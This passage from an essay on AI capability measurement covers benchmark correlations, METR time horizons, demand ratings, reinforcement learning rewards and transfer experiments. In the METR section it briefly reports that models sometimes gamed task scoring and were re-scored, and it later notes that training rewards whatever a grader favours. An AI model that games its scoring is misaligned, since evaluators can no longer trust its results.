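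Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* (2025) applies principal component analysis to a broader set of benchmarks, all created since 2023. The first component explained about half of the variance. With many benchmarks, this share is close to the average correlation between them, so the average correlation here is very roughly 0.5, well below the other figure from the same group. A second component was borderline statistically significant. Models that scored high on it were good at tasks that involve operating software over many steps, and relatively bad at vision and advanced mathematics. The five highest-scoring models were all versions of Anthropic's Claude.

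Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026), in *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, also found two dimensions, in a table of 84 models and 133 benchmarks with 23% of its cells filled. All 133 benchmarks had positive weights on the first dimension. The second separated benchmarks for coding and long documents from those for competition mathematics and web research. They then hid half of each model's known scores and predicted them from the rest. The median error was 4.6 points, which is small enough for a rough estimate of a model's performance.

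Most of these benchmarks are exams or puzzles, but four of the 12 in *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) imitate paid professional work or extended use of tools. Its table, from July 2026, covers 96 model configurations, each a model at one setting, such as more or less time to reason. The first component accounted for 79% of the variance in scores, and the four work-like benchmarks did not form a factor of their own. The average score on the other 11 benchmarks accounted for a mean of 77% of the variance in each of these four. Using several factors instead of one raised this to 81%, a small but statistically reliable gain.

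Models that do well in one creative domain tend to do well in others. *AGC-Bench* (2026) reports scores for 83 models in six creative domains, including storytelling, and a single factor accounts for 81.5% of the variance in those scores. The factor remains after the analysis removes what reasoning ability can explain, so a model's reasoning score would not fully predict its creative performance.

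### One number for each model

If one dimension captures most of the differences, one number per model should be a fair summary. Epoch AI publishes such a number, the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines 41 benchmarks. Averaging the raw scores would not work, because few models have taken all the same tests and some tests are much harder than others. The index instead gives each model a capability and each benchmark a difficulty and a slope, and fits them all together so that the curve matches the known scores as closely as possible:

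expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−slope × (capability − difficulty)))

Epoch AI sets the scale by assigning 130 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from 2024, and 150 to GPT-5, from 2025. For an invented benchmark with a difficulty of 145 and a slope of 0.1, the formula predicts a score of 18% for the first model and 62% for the second. Two models that have never taken the same test can be compared through other models whose results link their tests. In theory, a ten-point gain is equally impressive anywhere on the scale. Lewis argues that no such unit exists for AI capability.

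The same method can produce an index for a single field. Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) finds that most Claude models score higher in software and lower in mathematics than their general index would predict, but for two recent versions the gap in mathematics was under one point. These differences matter to someone choosing a model, but they are small compared with the 20-point gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5.

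### What a correlation of 0.68 allows

Epoch AI's correlation of 0.68 between benchmarks in different categories is high by the standards of psychology, but it allows many exceptions. If we treat it as an ordinary correlation between normally distributed scores, a model one standard deviation above average in mathematics is ahead of about 84% of models, and its expected programming score is 0.68 standard deviations above average. Actual programming scores scatter around that expected score with a standard deviation of √(1 − 0.68²), or 0.73. The model scores below average in programming if it falls more than 0.68 ÷ 0.73 = 0.93 of these standard deviations below the expected score, which happens about 18% of the time.

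The chance that a model scores below average on a second test drops to 3% if it scores two standard deviations above average on the first. For people, if the correlation between two tests is 0.475, in the middle of the human range, someone one standard deviation above average on one test has about a 29% chance of being below average on the other. A mathematics score is thus a better guide to a language model's other scores than to a person's, at least for tests like these.

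"Average" here means average among the models in the table. Standardising removes the level of the scores, so the correlations can't reveal a weakness that all models share. If every model lost 30 points on a programming benchmark, the correlations would stay the same. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) found a general factor among 156 models, and then gave ten models some simple tests that psychologists use on people. In one, the player opens boxes to find hidden tokens, and should avoid boxes already known to be empty or used up. People with a record of past moves scored about 0.98 out of 1. GPT-5, with the same kind of record, scored 0.63 when it saw the boxes only as an image and 0.99 when it also had a text description. Several weaker models scored near zero on the harder image version.

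Given these correlations, a language model that is better than others at mathematics will probably be better at programming too. This does not imply that a model that outperforms most mathematicians will also outperform most programmers, because that depends on how models compare with people in each field.

### Why the correlations may mislead

Models released years apart differ on almost every test. Suppose half the models in a table are old and half are new. Within each generation, mathematics and programming scores are unrelated, but the new models are three standard deviations better at both. The correlation across all the models is then 0.69, even though mathematics scores don't help predict which of two models from the same generation is better at programming. Epoch AI warns that this effect explains some of its higher correlations, because certain benchmarks cover many years of models.

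Real models are less extreme than this example. When Krakauer subtracted the upward trend over time from each of the five benchmarks, the average correlation fell from 0.82 to 0.71, and the first component's share fell from 90% to 77%. In Zhu's table, release date accounted for about half of the variation in the general factor. Adjusting for release date reduced the factor's share of the variance that benchmarks have in common from 74.5% to 59.6%. The 95% interval for this drop runs from −5 to 33 percentage points, so the true effect might be large or zero.

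A company choosing between two current models should remove the trend, but someone predicting what next year's models will do has reason to keep it, because it records models improving at many things together. The trend also reflects what developers chose to work on, and it can't show whether the improvement comes from one shared ability or many separate efforts.

Model size has a similar effect, because companies often release large and small models at about the same time. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, argues that the dominant factor in such studies is often little more than a proxy for size. According to Zhu, controlling for size lowered the average correlation in Kearns's data from 0.64 to 0.48, which is about the human level. Kearns then built a latent-variable model in which size influences several abilities, and those abilities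 determine the scores, with some measurement error. The dominant factor disappeared, and the estimated abilities predicted results on unseen tests better than an existing method that derives abilities from scores but ignores measurement error. Size is still a real cause of ability, but if it explains much of the correlation, abilities should be less strongly correlated among models of the same size.

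The models are also less independent of one another than schoolchildren are. Krakauer points out that they learn from overlapping collections of internet text, so two models may share a strength because they were trained on the same pages. Developers also work to improve their models' scores on the main benchmarks. A company that puts effort into both a mathematics test and a programming test will raise both scores, even if the two skills are unrelated. Epoch AI acknowledges that its index can overestimate models tuned to particular benchmarks, and sees some evidence that developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download, tune their models this way more aggressively.

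An analysis can find only the factors that its tests can reveal. Nineteen sections of one exam will tend to yield one factor, while a more varied set may yield several. The number of factors also depends on the rule for deciding how many to keep. Zhu cites work by Maimon and colleagues that used a more permissive rule than parallel analysis and found eight factors among 60 models and 44 benchmarks. Tests that every model fails drop out because identical scores have no variance to analyse, and Ilić removed subtests on which too many models did no better than guessing. Score tables therefore provide little evidence about dangerous abilities that models don't yet have or that nobody has turned into a benchmark. Sustained action against determined human opponents is hard to test for both reasons.

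### Whether reasoning models weakened the general factor

Since September 2024, developers have released reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. If this extra reasoning helped with mathematics much more than with other tasks, abilities that used to rise together might have begun to improve separately. Krakauer divides the history of language models into four periods and analyses each on the same four benchmarks, which cover general knowledge, school arithmetic, competition mathematics and programming.

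| Period | Models | Average correlation | Share of the first component |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 0.72 | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 0.90 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 0.73 | 80% |
| From September 2024 | 4 | 0.43 | 64% |

The share fell from 92% to 64%, but the last figure rests on four models. When Krakauer shuffled the scores of the seven models in the third period, the first component still held at least 64% of the variance one time in twenty. With four models, chance would produce such a share more often. The 64% figure therefore can't show whether the general factor weakened, vanished or stayed the same, and Krakauer presents it as a description pending more data.

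A firmer comparison adds the graduate-level science benchmark and uses seven models from each of the two middle periods. The share falls from 92% to 77%, still well above the figure for shuffled scores. Krakauer attributes the fall to companies starting to specialise in different designs and skills. Reasoning models can't have caused it, because they arrived only as the later period ended. The tests themselves may also account for part of the fall. The average score rose from 59% to 80% between the two periods, and as models approach full marks, the differences between them become smaller and depend more on chance.

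In later and larger samples, the general factor has not broken up into separate abilities. Zhu's 96 configurations date from well into the era of reasoning models, and their first component accounts for 79% of the variance. At least 51 of the 84 models in Zeng and Papailiopoulos' table are reasoning models, and in the parts of that table with no missing scores, the first component accounts for between 78% and 90%. Both samples mix models of different ages and sizes, which raises the first component's share, so the general factor may still have weakened among models of similar age and size.

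### Which systems the correlations cover

A correlation between abilities describes the group that researchers measured. Spearman's finding holds for people but does not extend to calculators, which are excellent at arithmetic and have no vocabulary. All of the AI studies above sampled language models, which share a broadly similar design and learn from similar text. The studies did not include recommender systems or chess programs, most of which could not take the tests.

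If researchers added film recommenders to the table, they would presumably do well at ranking films for users whose viewing records they hold, and score zero on mathematics, programming and science. The correlation between film ranking and the other tests might even turn negative. That would result from mixing two kinds of machine, and would not be evidence about whether language models that are better at mathematics are also better at ranking films.

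The general factor therefore gives no reason to infer from Lowry's poor Netflix suggestions that language models are weak at anything. Poor suggestions from a language model could be evidence of other weaknesses, because it belongs to the population in which abilities have tended to rise together. Someone would still have to measure how strongly film advice correlates with the other tests before using it to predict results on them.

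## How widely competence varies between tasks

Correlations between scores show how models compare with one another, but not how much a single model's competence varies between tasks. Measuring that variation requires a common scale for very different tasks. METR, a non-profit research organisation, uses the time a skilled person needs to complete each task. It summarises each model's performance by a time horizon, which is the length of task, on this scale, that the model completes with a stated probability, usually 50%.

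### From timed people to a time horizon

According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR measures task length by paying professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years of experience on average, to attempt self-contained tasks that a program can score. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful attempts' times, so a task that takes one person an hour and another four hours counts as two hours long. About four people typically attempted each task, according to a reanalysis by the statisticians Nguyen and Fithian (2026), *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*. For 29% of the 228 tasks, METR had no valid timing, for example because too few people succeeded, so it used an expert's estimate instead.

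METR then gives the model the same instructions, along with tools, and runs it six times on each task. Reviewers look for runs in which the model gamed the scoring, and re-score them. Finally, METR fits a logistic curve, which is S-shaped and falls from near 100% on very short tasks to near zero on very long ones:

p = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−b × (log₂ h − log₂ t)))

Here p is the probability that the model succeeds at a task of length t, and h is its 50% horizon. The slope b sets how quickly p falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the two logarithms cancel and p is 50%.

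A model with a horizon of 100 minutes and a slope of 0.6, roughly the average on METR's software tasks, has a 77% chance of succeeding at a 25-minute task. The task is two doublings shorter than the horizon, so b × (log₂ h − log₂ t) is 0.6 × 2 = 1.2. The chance drops to 23% for a 400-minute task, which is two doublings longer than the horizon. An 80% chance of success requires the same quantity to equal the natural logarithm of 4, or 1.39. That takes 2.3 doublings, so the 80% horizon is about 20 minutes, a fifth of the 100-minute horizon.

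The gap between a model's 50% and 80% horizons is larger when its success rate falls more gradually with task length, giving a flatter slope. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) puts the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.5, a November 2025 model from Anthropic, at about five hours. Its 80% horizon was only 27 minutes. These figures imply a slope of about 0.4, so the model failed at a fair number of short tasks while succeeding at some very long ones.

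The horizon measures the difficulty of tasks, though people often take it for the time a model can work without supervision. Models are usually several times faster than people at the tasks they can do. The people METR times are also new to each task, so a two-hour task is one that a new hire or a freelancer could do in two hours. Someone who already knew the project would need less time.

Even within software, a model can succeed every time at one task and fail every time at another that takes people equally long. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes, meaning that it was estimated to succeed half the time at tasks that take people that long. Among tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it succeeded every time at about a third, failed every time at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Nguyen and Fithian find that, across 26 models, when a model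 attempted the same task repeatedly, all its attempts had the same result in 83% of cases. If task length were all that mattered and each attempt were independent, the figure would be about 60%.

### Horizons outside software

METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (July 2025) compares nine existing benchmarks, for which many models had published scores, to see whether METR's earlier results held for other kinds of work. Where a benchmark reported only an overall score, METR assumed a slope of 0.6 and searched for the horizon at which the formula, applied to the benchmark's task lengths, would reproduce that score.

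For software, mathematics contests and science questions, the leading models had horizons of roughly 50 to 200 minutes, which were doubling every two to six months. For visual computer use, in which a model operates websites and desktop programs as a person would, horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter, or 1 to 2.5 minutes if the software horizon was 100 minutes. A model with a 2-minute horizon and a slope of 0.6 has about a 10% chance of completing a 25-minute task, compared with the 77% that the same formula gave for a software task of that length.

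Horizons in computer use were growing about as fast as in software but were about two years behind. Inaccurate mouse clicks may explain some of the gap. The OSWorld paper, which introduced one of the benchmarks, traced 75% of the failures it examined to them. But models also did badly on a second benchmark, WebArena, which gave them the underlying structure of each web page instead of a picture, and inaccurate clicks might not explain those failures. Horizons in self-driving, for which METR used data on Tesla's software, were growing much more slowly. They doubled about every 20 months, compared with about every three months on a benchmark of competition mathematics.

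METR could not calculate a sensible horizon for questions about videos. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 82% of questions correctly when the video was under two minutes long and 67% when it ran for 30 to 60 minutes. If the decline continued at that rate, success would fall below 50% only for videos longer than 1,000 minutes, which would suggest a horizon of over 16 hours at a time when the software horizon was under four hours. METR rejects this reading because answering a question about a longer video doesn't require many more steps, and a person can skip through the video. Price was no better as a measure of difficulty on a benchmark of freelance programming jobs, where OpenAI's o1 did about as well on expensive jobs as on cheap ones.

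METR calls the result for any single benchmark fairly noisy. Many of the benchmarks had no timed human attempts, so METR estimated their task lengths, and some horizons fall outside the range of task lengths in the benchmark. The choice of domains matters more than this noise, because researchers build benchmarks from tasks that are cheap to run and score, and developers can train on these tasks more easily. METR points out that the benchmarks mostly leave out the skills needed for management and nursing, the two most common highly paid occupations in the United States. It expects horizons across all economically valuable work to vary by several orders of magnitude.

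METR's regular measurements have since covered mainly software, machine learning and cybersecurity, where the longest horizon had reached 27 hours by November 2026. The 2025 growth rates allow rough projections for other domains. A computer-use horizon of 2 minutes in March 2025, doubling every four months, would have reached about an hour by November 2026. The software horizon would still be about 25 times as long. The self-driving horizon would have doubled only once in those 20 months. These projections rely on noisy data, and progress in either domain may have sped up or stalled.

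### The November 2026 update

By May 2026 METR's tasks were close to being too easy to measure the best models, and METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Six months later it published results on new and harder tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that public models have horizons of up to 27 hours on the new tasks with checkable answers, compared with about an hour for the best model in March 2025. Horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months. On METR's coding and optimisation tasks, models usually match or beat the skilled people it tested. If the slope is still about 0.6, a model with a 27-hour horizon succeeds four times in five at tasks that take people about five and a half hours.

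The update also covers judgment tasks, which have no quick and clear check. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of a report in MIT Technology Review, describes two of them. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers scored the designs and reportedly found none useful. In the other, models rated philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

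The poor result on evaluation design is less bad if METR's staff would also reject most proposals from qualified people. Most first ideas for an evaluation presumably fail, and near misses don't show up when designs are rated only "useful" or "not useful". Still, a model that could design evaluations as well as it does METR's programming would presumably have produced at least one design that the staff wanted.

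METR had used a test of philosophical argument before, in its evaluation of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.1. In its summary of that evaluation (September 2026), METR calls the test Language Model Conceptual Argumentation, and the November result probably comes from the same test. *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026) describes the scoring. The dataset contains 287 positions and 763 human-written critiques of them. A human rater gave each critique a mark between 0 and 1 on seven dimensions, including overall quality, clarity and correctness. The model reads the position and the critique and gives its own marks, and its penalty grows as they get further from the rater's. Overall quality carries half the weight, so if the rater gives a critique 0.7 overall and the model gives it 0.5 but agrees on everything else, the penalty is 0.1.

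The test therefore measures agreement with one person's judgment. A model may do badly because it can't tell a strong objection from a weak one, or because it has a different but defensible view of what makes an objection strong. If other people agree with the rater more closely than models do, that favours the first explanation, but it isn't conclusive, because people with similar training may share the same tastes in argument. Judgment tasks in general lack a clear check, so evidence that models are bad at them is also less certain than evidence about their coding ability.

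METR's evaluation of Claude Mythos 5 (June 2026) shows the same contrast. The model attempted 38 of METR's hardest software tasks and solved some that no public model had solved in METR's earlier tests. But on a more open-ended research task, it made poor choices about which measures of success to focus on and which information to prioritise.

Models' judgment is improving too. Kinniment and colleagues find improvement on tasks that are hard to score, though it is less clear that it is as fast as on tasks that are easy to score. Epoch AI found signs on three measures that AI progress had sped up, but all were concentrated in programming and mathematics. It warns that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks whose answers are harder to verify. The 3.6-month doubling time therefore describes one family of tasks. Naam (2026) argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that horizons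 for real work inside AI companies are much shorter and growing more slowly.

### How firm the estimates are

Long tasks are expensive to build and to time, so there are few of them. In January 2026, METR enlarged its suite from 170 tasks to 228, and the number that take people eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31, according to METR's announcement (2026). The estimates for the strongest models depend heavily on those 31. Cotra, who works at METR, reports a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. She adds that the human completion times for long tasks are more often guesses. When a model solves nearly everything in the suite, researchers can't tell from the tasks where its success would begin to fall, and small choices in the analysis matter more. For example, correcting one mistake lowered the horizons of recent models by up to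 20%, according to METR's note on modelling assumptions (March 2026). The longer tasks in the November update address this shortage.

The growth rate of METR's time horizons is more reliable than the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated the results while allowing for errors in the human times. For example, METR ignores people's failed attempts, so a task that most people fail can look as easy as one that everybody finishes. Counting the failures made the horizons 28% to 47% longer. A systematic error in the human times as large as the typical difference between two people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

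If every estimate of how long a task takes humans were twice as long as it should be, every horizon would double too, and the time between doublings would stay the same. But an error that grows with task length would change the time between doublings. For instance, METR may have given its harder tasks to stronger people, which would make those tasks look shorter than they are. ErnestScribbler could not test for this with the public data.

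Nguyen and Fithian question a more basic assumption in METR's formula, that equal steps in the logarithm of human time are equal steps in difficulty for AI. Under this assumption, going from 3 minutes to 30 adds as much difficulty as going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, since both are tenfold increases. To check this, Nguyen and Fithian estimated a separate difficulty for each of the 228 tasks, based on which models had solved it, and then fitted a flexible curve relating human time to difficulty. The curve is close to a straight line over most of the range but nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so a task that takes a person 25 minutes was hardly more difficult for these models than one that takes 3 minutes.

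To test the curve on new tasks, Nguyen and Fithian divided METR's 79 families of similar tasks into five groups, fitted their statistical models to four, and predicted the results on the fifth. Their predictions were better than the straight line's on all 12 measures of accuracy they tried. Much of the gain came from AI models with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes, mostly from the GPT-4 period. For the strongest AI models, the methods gave nearly the same success curves.

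The reanalysis therefore changes estimates of past AI progress more than estimates of current ability. When horizons rose from 4 to 15 minutes, models had probably improved much less than METR's chart suggests. But Nguyen and Fithian also estimated each model's overall ability without converting it to human time, and after rescaling, these estimates matched METR's original horizons almost perfectly. The chart may therefore track ability at software tasks well, even where its units are misleading.

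Their warning about longer tasks is more relevant to current models. The longest tasks in the data take people about 30 hours, and difficulty may not keep rising at the same rate beyond that. If the curve has another flat stretch between one day and one week, a model could cross it with a small improvement, and the chart would show a large jump. A steep stretch would make real progress look like a stall. Anyone who extends the trend to tasks of a month or a year assumes that the curve has no such stretches.

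### Rating tasks by what they demand

The time a person needs for a task combines every source of difficulty into one number. ADeLe, short for "annotated demand levels", instead rates each test question on 18 separate scales, which cover kinds of thinking and kinds of knowledge. A rating of 0 means the question demands almost nothing of that kind, and 5+ means it demands more than the highest level the rating guide describes. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) reports that the first version covers 16,108 questions from 63 tasks in 20 benchmarks, for a total of nearly 290,000 ratings.

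A model that has answered these questions gets an ability score on each scale. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) defines ability as the level of demand at which the model succeeds half the time, provided the question's other demands are lower. This is the same idea as a 50% horizon, with rated demand in place of human time. The 18 scores form an ability profile, which is jagged if the model scores high on some scales and low on others.

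Suppose, using invented figures, that a model has an ability of 4.3 in reasoning and 2.5 in specialist knowledge, and that a logistic curve with a slope of 2 describes both scales. The model has a 93% chance of correctly answering a question that requires level 3 reasoning and little else, but a 27% chance on one that requires level 3 specialist knowledge and little else. If both questions take a person half an hour, the model's time horizon would predict the same chance of success on both.

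Many real questions are demanding in several ways at once, so a curve for a single demand is not enough. Researchers can train a predictor, called an assessor, on a model's successes and failures and all 18 ratings of each question. Once someone has rated a new question's demands, the assessor estimates the model's chance of success. An assessor needs only these ratings, whereas Zeng and Papailiopoulos' method for predicting missing scores works only if other models have already taken the benchmark.

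Time horizons predict AI performance less well on tasks that differ more from those used to measure them. Across METR's software suite as a whole, human time accounts for at least half of the variation in difficulty, which meets Nguyen and Fithian's standard for a good predictor. Their flexible curve also remained accurate on families of tasks left out of the fitting, though these were still software tasks that a program could score. Outside software, the predictions are worse. Video length predicted almost nothing, and on a benchmark of graduate-level science questions, human time became a weaker predictor as models approached full marks. Nguyen and Fithian also cite a 2026 study by Mertens and colleagues, who found that human time was a poor predictor of AI success over a broad range of economically relevant tasks.

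Demand ratings should carry over better to a task from a new field, because they describe the task in terms that don't depend on the field. A legal question and a chemistry question can require the same level of reasoning but different knowledge, and their profiles would show both. But ADeLe's first version covers only text, so it can't predict the failures with images and mouse clicks that held models back in computer use. It also describes only the demands that its scales include. Much of the difficulty of a 27-hour programming project may lie in keeping hundreds of steps consistent. A profile built from exam questions could easily miss this, while the time a person needs for the project reflects it at least roughly. The horizon is probably the better guide for a long software project, and the profile is probably better for a short written question in an unfamiliar subject.

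Picking a film for a friend takes a person perhaps two minutes. With a 27-hour horizon and a slope of 0.6, the formula predicts that a model will succeed at a two-minute task 99.7% of the time. That prediction is not credible for picking films, because the formula comes from software tasks whose instructions contain nearly everything the solver needs. A person picking a film for a friend relies on years of acquaintance, which the two-minute figure does not include. A demand rating could record that the task requires knowledge of one particular person, but a model's score on general knowledge would not show whether it has that knowledge.

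## Why competence is uneven and whether weak areas catch up

A model asked to choose a film for a user's friend may choose badly, however capable it is, if it knows nothing about the friend. Missing information is one cause of uneven competence, but there are others. A skill may hardly appear in the training data, developers may have no way to reward it, or the model may perceive the task poorly. Some of these causes could disappear suddenly and others may last for years, so we can predict little from a weakness until we know its cause.

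### What the training data covers

Outsiders rarely know what data a commercial model was pre-trained on, which makes it hard to test how much coverage matters. Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, avoided this problem by training small models from scratch on artificial arithmetic problems. Each problem was a chain of up to 20 operations presented as a story, such as one about animals in a zoo or teachers in a school. The pre-training data included chains of every length in one story setting but only the shortest chains in another, and the researchers varied how many of these short chains they included. All the models then received the same reinforcement learning on 200,000 problems, half of them from the rarer setting.

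When the rarer setting made up 0% or 0.1% of the pre-training data, the later training failed to carry the skill over to it. At 1% it succeeded, even on chains of 20 operations. The arithmetic was the same in both settings, so a model can have a skill and still fail to apply it in a setting it has hardly seen. The small amount of data needed suggests that developers can fix some weak areas easily once they notice them. However, these models were tiny, and real skills are harder to divide into separate settings than stories about zoos and schools.

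### One training step on a coding problem

Reinforcement learning strengthens behaviour that a model already produces now and then, which is why a little earlier exposure matters so much. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, used a common version of the method on a mixture of mathematics and programming problems. For a programming problem, one training step goes like this:

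1. The model writes 16 programs for the same problem. They differ because text generation is partly random.
2. A computer runs each program on ten tests. The reward is the share of tests it passes.
3. The training software compares each reward with the others in the group:

   advantage = (reward − average of the 16 rewards) ÷ standard deviation of the 16 rewards

4. The software adjusts the model slightly, so that it becomes more likely to write the programs with a positive advantage and less likely to write those with a negative one.

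Suppose four programs pass every test, eight pass half and four pass none. The average reward is 0.5 and the standard deviation is about 0.35, so the advantages are +1.4, 0 and −1.4. If all 16 programs fail every test, or all 16 pass every test, no program is better than the average and the model learns nothing from the problem. Zhang and colleagues likewise found that training extended their models' abilities only when the problems were slightly too hard for them.

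Each step in the experiment by Cheng and colleagues used 8,192 attempts at 512 problems. Over 200 steps the model made about 1.6 million attempts, and nobody had to grade them by hand. The essay *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* argues that AI comes to solve easily checked tasks because training on them can run for many steps, each giving a lot of information about what worked. It also says that almost all popular benchmarks of the past ten years have been easy to check.

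### What is missing when the task is to choose a research question

Suppose the model has to choose a laboratory's next research question. It can still write 16 proposals, but there are no tests to run on them. *From RLVR to RLSVR* (2026) formalises the difference. On a checkable task, training maximises the average of V(x, y), where x is the task, y is the model's answer, and V is a rule that scores a right answer 1 and a wrong one 0. On an open-ended task, the aim is to maximise the answer's quality, Q(x, y), but nobody has a rule for computing it.

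If the laboratory carried out every proposal to judge it by its outcome, and each took one researcher three months, a single training step of 8,192 proposals would take about 2,000 years of work. The outcomes would also make poor rewards, because they can depend on execution and luck as well as on the quality of the question. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan points out that true progress in research becomes clear only in retrospect, so it may not be possible to score a project even when it is finished.

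Developers therefore use substitutes. One is a reward model, a second model that learns from human preferences to score answers. Another is a rubric, a list of criteria for grading them. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey, describes how researchers use rubrics to extend reinforcement learning to tasks such as creative writing. Substitutes make training possible, but the training rewards whatever the grader scores highly. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) describes a model trained to write using a reward based on expert writing. Its sentence lengths, paragraphs and use of semicolons drifted away from human habits, and the researchers had to add automatic rewards for these features to bring them back. It is much harder to detect a research proposal that only sounds important than to count semicolons.

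### Perception, missing context and Moravec's paradox

Other weaknesses come from how a model receives a task or acts on it. Inaccurate mouse clicks held models back in computer use, and GPT-5 solved the hidden-token puzzle almost perfectly from text but not from an image. Better software or a text description can remove such obstacles without any improvement in reasoning. A person can supply much of the missing context even faster, for example by telling the model which films their friend loved, but no one can supply a missing reward for research questions that quickly.

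The roboticist Hans Moravec described the gap between reasoning and perception in *Mind Children* (1988). He wrote that it is comparatively easy to make computers perform like adults on intelligence tests or at checkers, but difficult or impossible to give them "the skills of a one-year-old when it comes to perception and mobility". He argued that seeing and moving feel effortless because they draw on something like a billion years of evolution, while deliberate reasoning is a thin, recent layer.

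The tasks Moravec called easy for computers are still easy for them. His claim about perception is now only partly true, because models describe photographs and transcribe speech well but can still lose track of a simple picture of boxes. Mobility has remained harder. METR's time horizons for self-driving doubled only about every 20 months, though driving is not a skill that one-year-olds have. Handling unfamiliar objects in an untidy house is probably still hard for machines, but none of the studies described so far measures it.

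Moravec's evolutionary account explains the rest of the unevenness poorly. People began choosing research questions about as recently as they began proving theorems, and they find both hard, yet models are much better at proofs. Differences in training data and rewards offer a reason for that gap. They also help explain Moravec's examples, since the internet holds trillions of words but very little data on what a hand feels when it picks up a cup.

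### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how prime numbers are distributed. He found it with the company's model Claude. The proof consists of about 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of an argument.

A day later the communities that maintain Lean and its mathematical library, Mathlib, certified the proof. Their statement, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), reports four checks. Experts had already confirmed that Mathlib states the hypothesis correctly. Dozens of people compiled the code without errors, and two independent tools confirmed that it proves exactly Mathlib's statement. Several proof checkers, written by different people in different programming languages, then accepted the proof.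 Human judgment was essential only for the wording of the hypothesis, and nobody had to understand the argument. This is a much stricter check than the one in the coding example, because a program can pass ten tests and still contain a mistake.

Finding the proof must have taken some judgment, because nobody reaches an argument of that length by trying steps at random. Alpöge and Claude had to decide which intermediate results were worth pursuing, but it is less clear how much of this Claude did. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) summarises a *Quanta Magazine* report that describes months of repeated, expert-guided work. The same report mentions 377 results that OpenAI released in October, most of them from a single prompt, so models can often do without such guidance.

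The proof is much weaker evidence about judgment on tasks where no check exists. Claude didn't have to come up with the question, which Bernhard Riemann had posed, or decide whether an answer was right, which Lean could check. No program can check whether a reader will learn anything from a proof. Alpöge released no human-readable paper, and said that written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. According to Torres, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson expects that it will take years to distil the ideas.

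Another event that day suggests that AI models have some competence even without a formal checker. A human-written, 940-page draft proof of the same hypothesis appeared online, and within hours readers using AI models had reported problems in it. But finding errors in a proof is closer to coding than to choosing a research question, because an expert can usually confirm an error once someone points it out.

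### One shared ability or many

Models' scores on different benchmarks rise together, which would be surprising if models improved only where developers could reward them. A single dimension accounts for much of the difference between models, and Epoch AI offers two explanations for it. On the "deep" explanation, one underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, so raising it improves the model at everything. On the "contingent" explanation, the abilities are separate and each needs its own work, but scores rise together because customers want models that do many things and developers work on all of them.

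Some AI systems have had narrow abilities and others broad ones. AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go program, was superhuman at Go and could do nothing else. A few years later, language models trained only to predict web text began to beat specialised systems on many language tasks.

The deep and contingent explanations predict different results on a task that no developer has trained for. If the deep explanation is right, each new model should do better on the task, roughly in line with its gain in general ability. If the contingent explanation is right, performance should stay about the same until a developer pays for the data and training. Existing benchmarks can't distinguish the two explanations, because developers may have worked on all of them. Epoch AI suggests trying an unusual benchmark that no model has seen, but admits that outsiders don't know what would be unusual for a model whose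 training data is secret. It took Claude's relative weakness in mathematics at the time as slight evidence for the contingent explanation. That weakness has since nearly disappeared, which is consistent with both explanations.

### Experiments on transfer

Researchers can test the question more directly by training a model on one subject and measuring its performance on others. An improvement that carries over is called transfer.

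Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, trained copies of Qwen3-14B, a 14-billion-parameter model, on the same mathematics problems in two ways. Reinforcement learning raised the model's score on a mathematics competition from 13% to 56% and its programming score from 30% to 41%, while its score for following instructions stayed at about 70%. Training it to imitate a stronger model's solutions raised its mathematics score nearly as much, to 52%, but lowered its programming score to 22% and its instruction-following score to 42%. Models with similar mathematics scores can therefore differ widely on other tasks.

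Transfer also depends on which skill is tested. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Domains Interact*, trained a 4-billion-parameter model on 5,000 problems from one subject at a time. One subject was logic puzzles in which each character either always lies or always tells the truth. Training on mathematics raised the score on these puzzles from 21% to 30%, while training on the puzzles themselves raised it to 98%. The mathematics score rose by 18 to 26 points whichever subject the model trained on. Yang and colleagues suspect that pre-training had included plenty of mathematics and few such puzzles, so that almost any further training could bring out mathematical ability the model already had.

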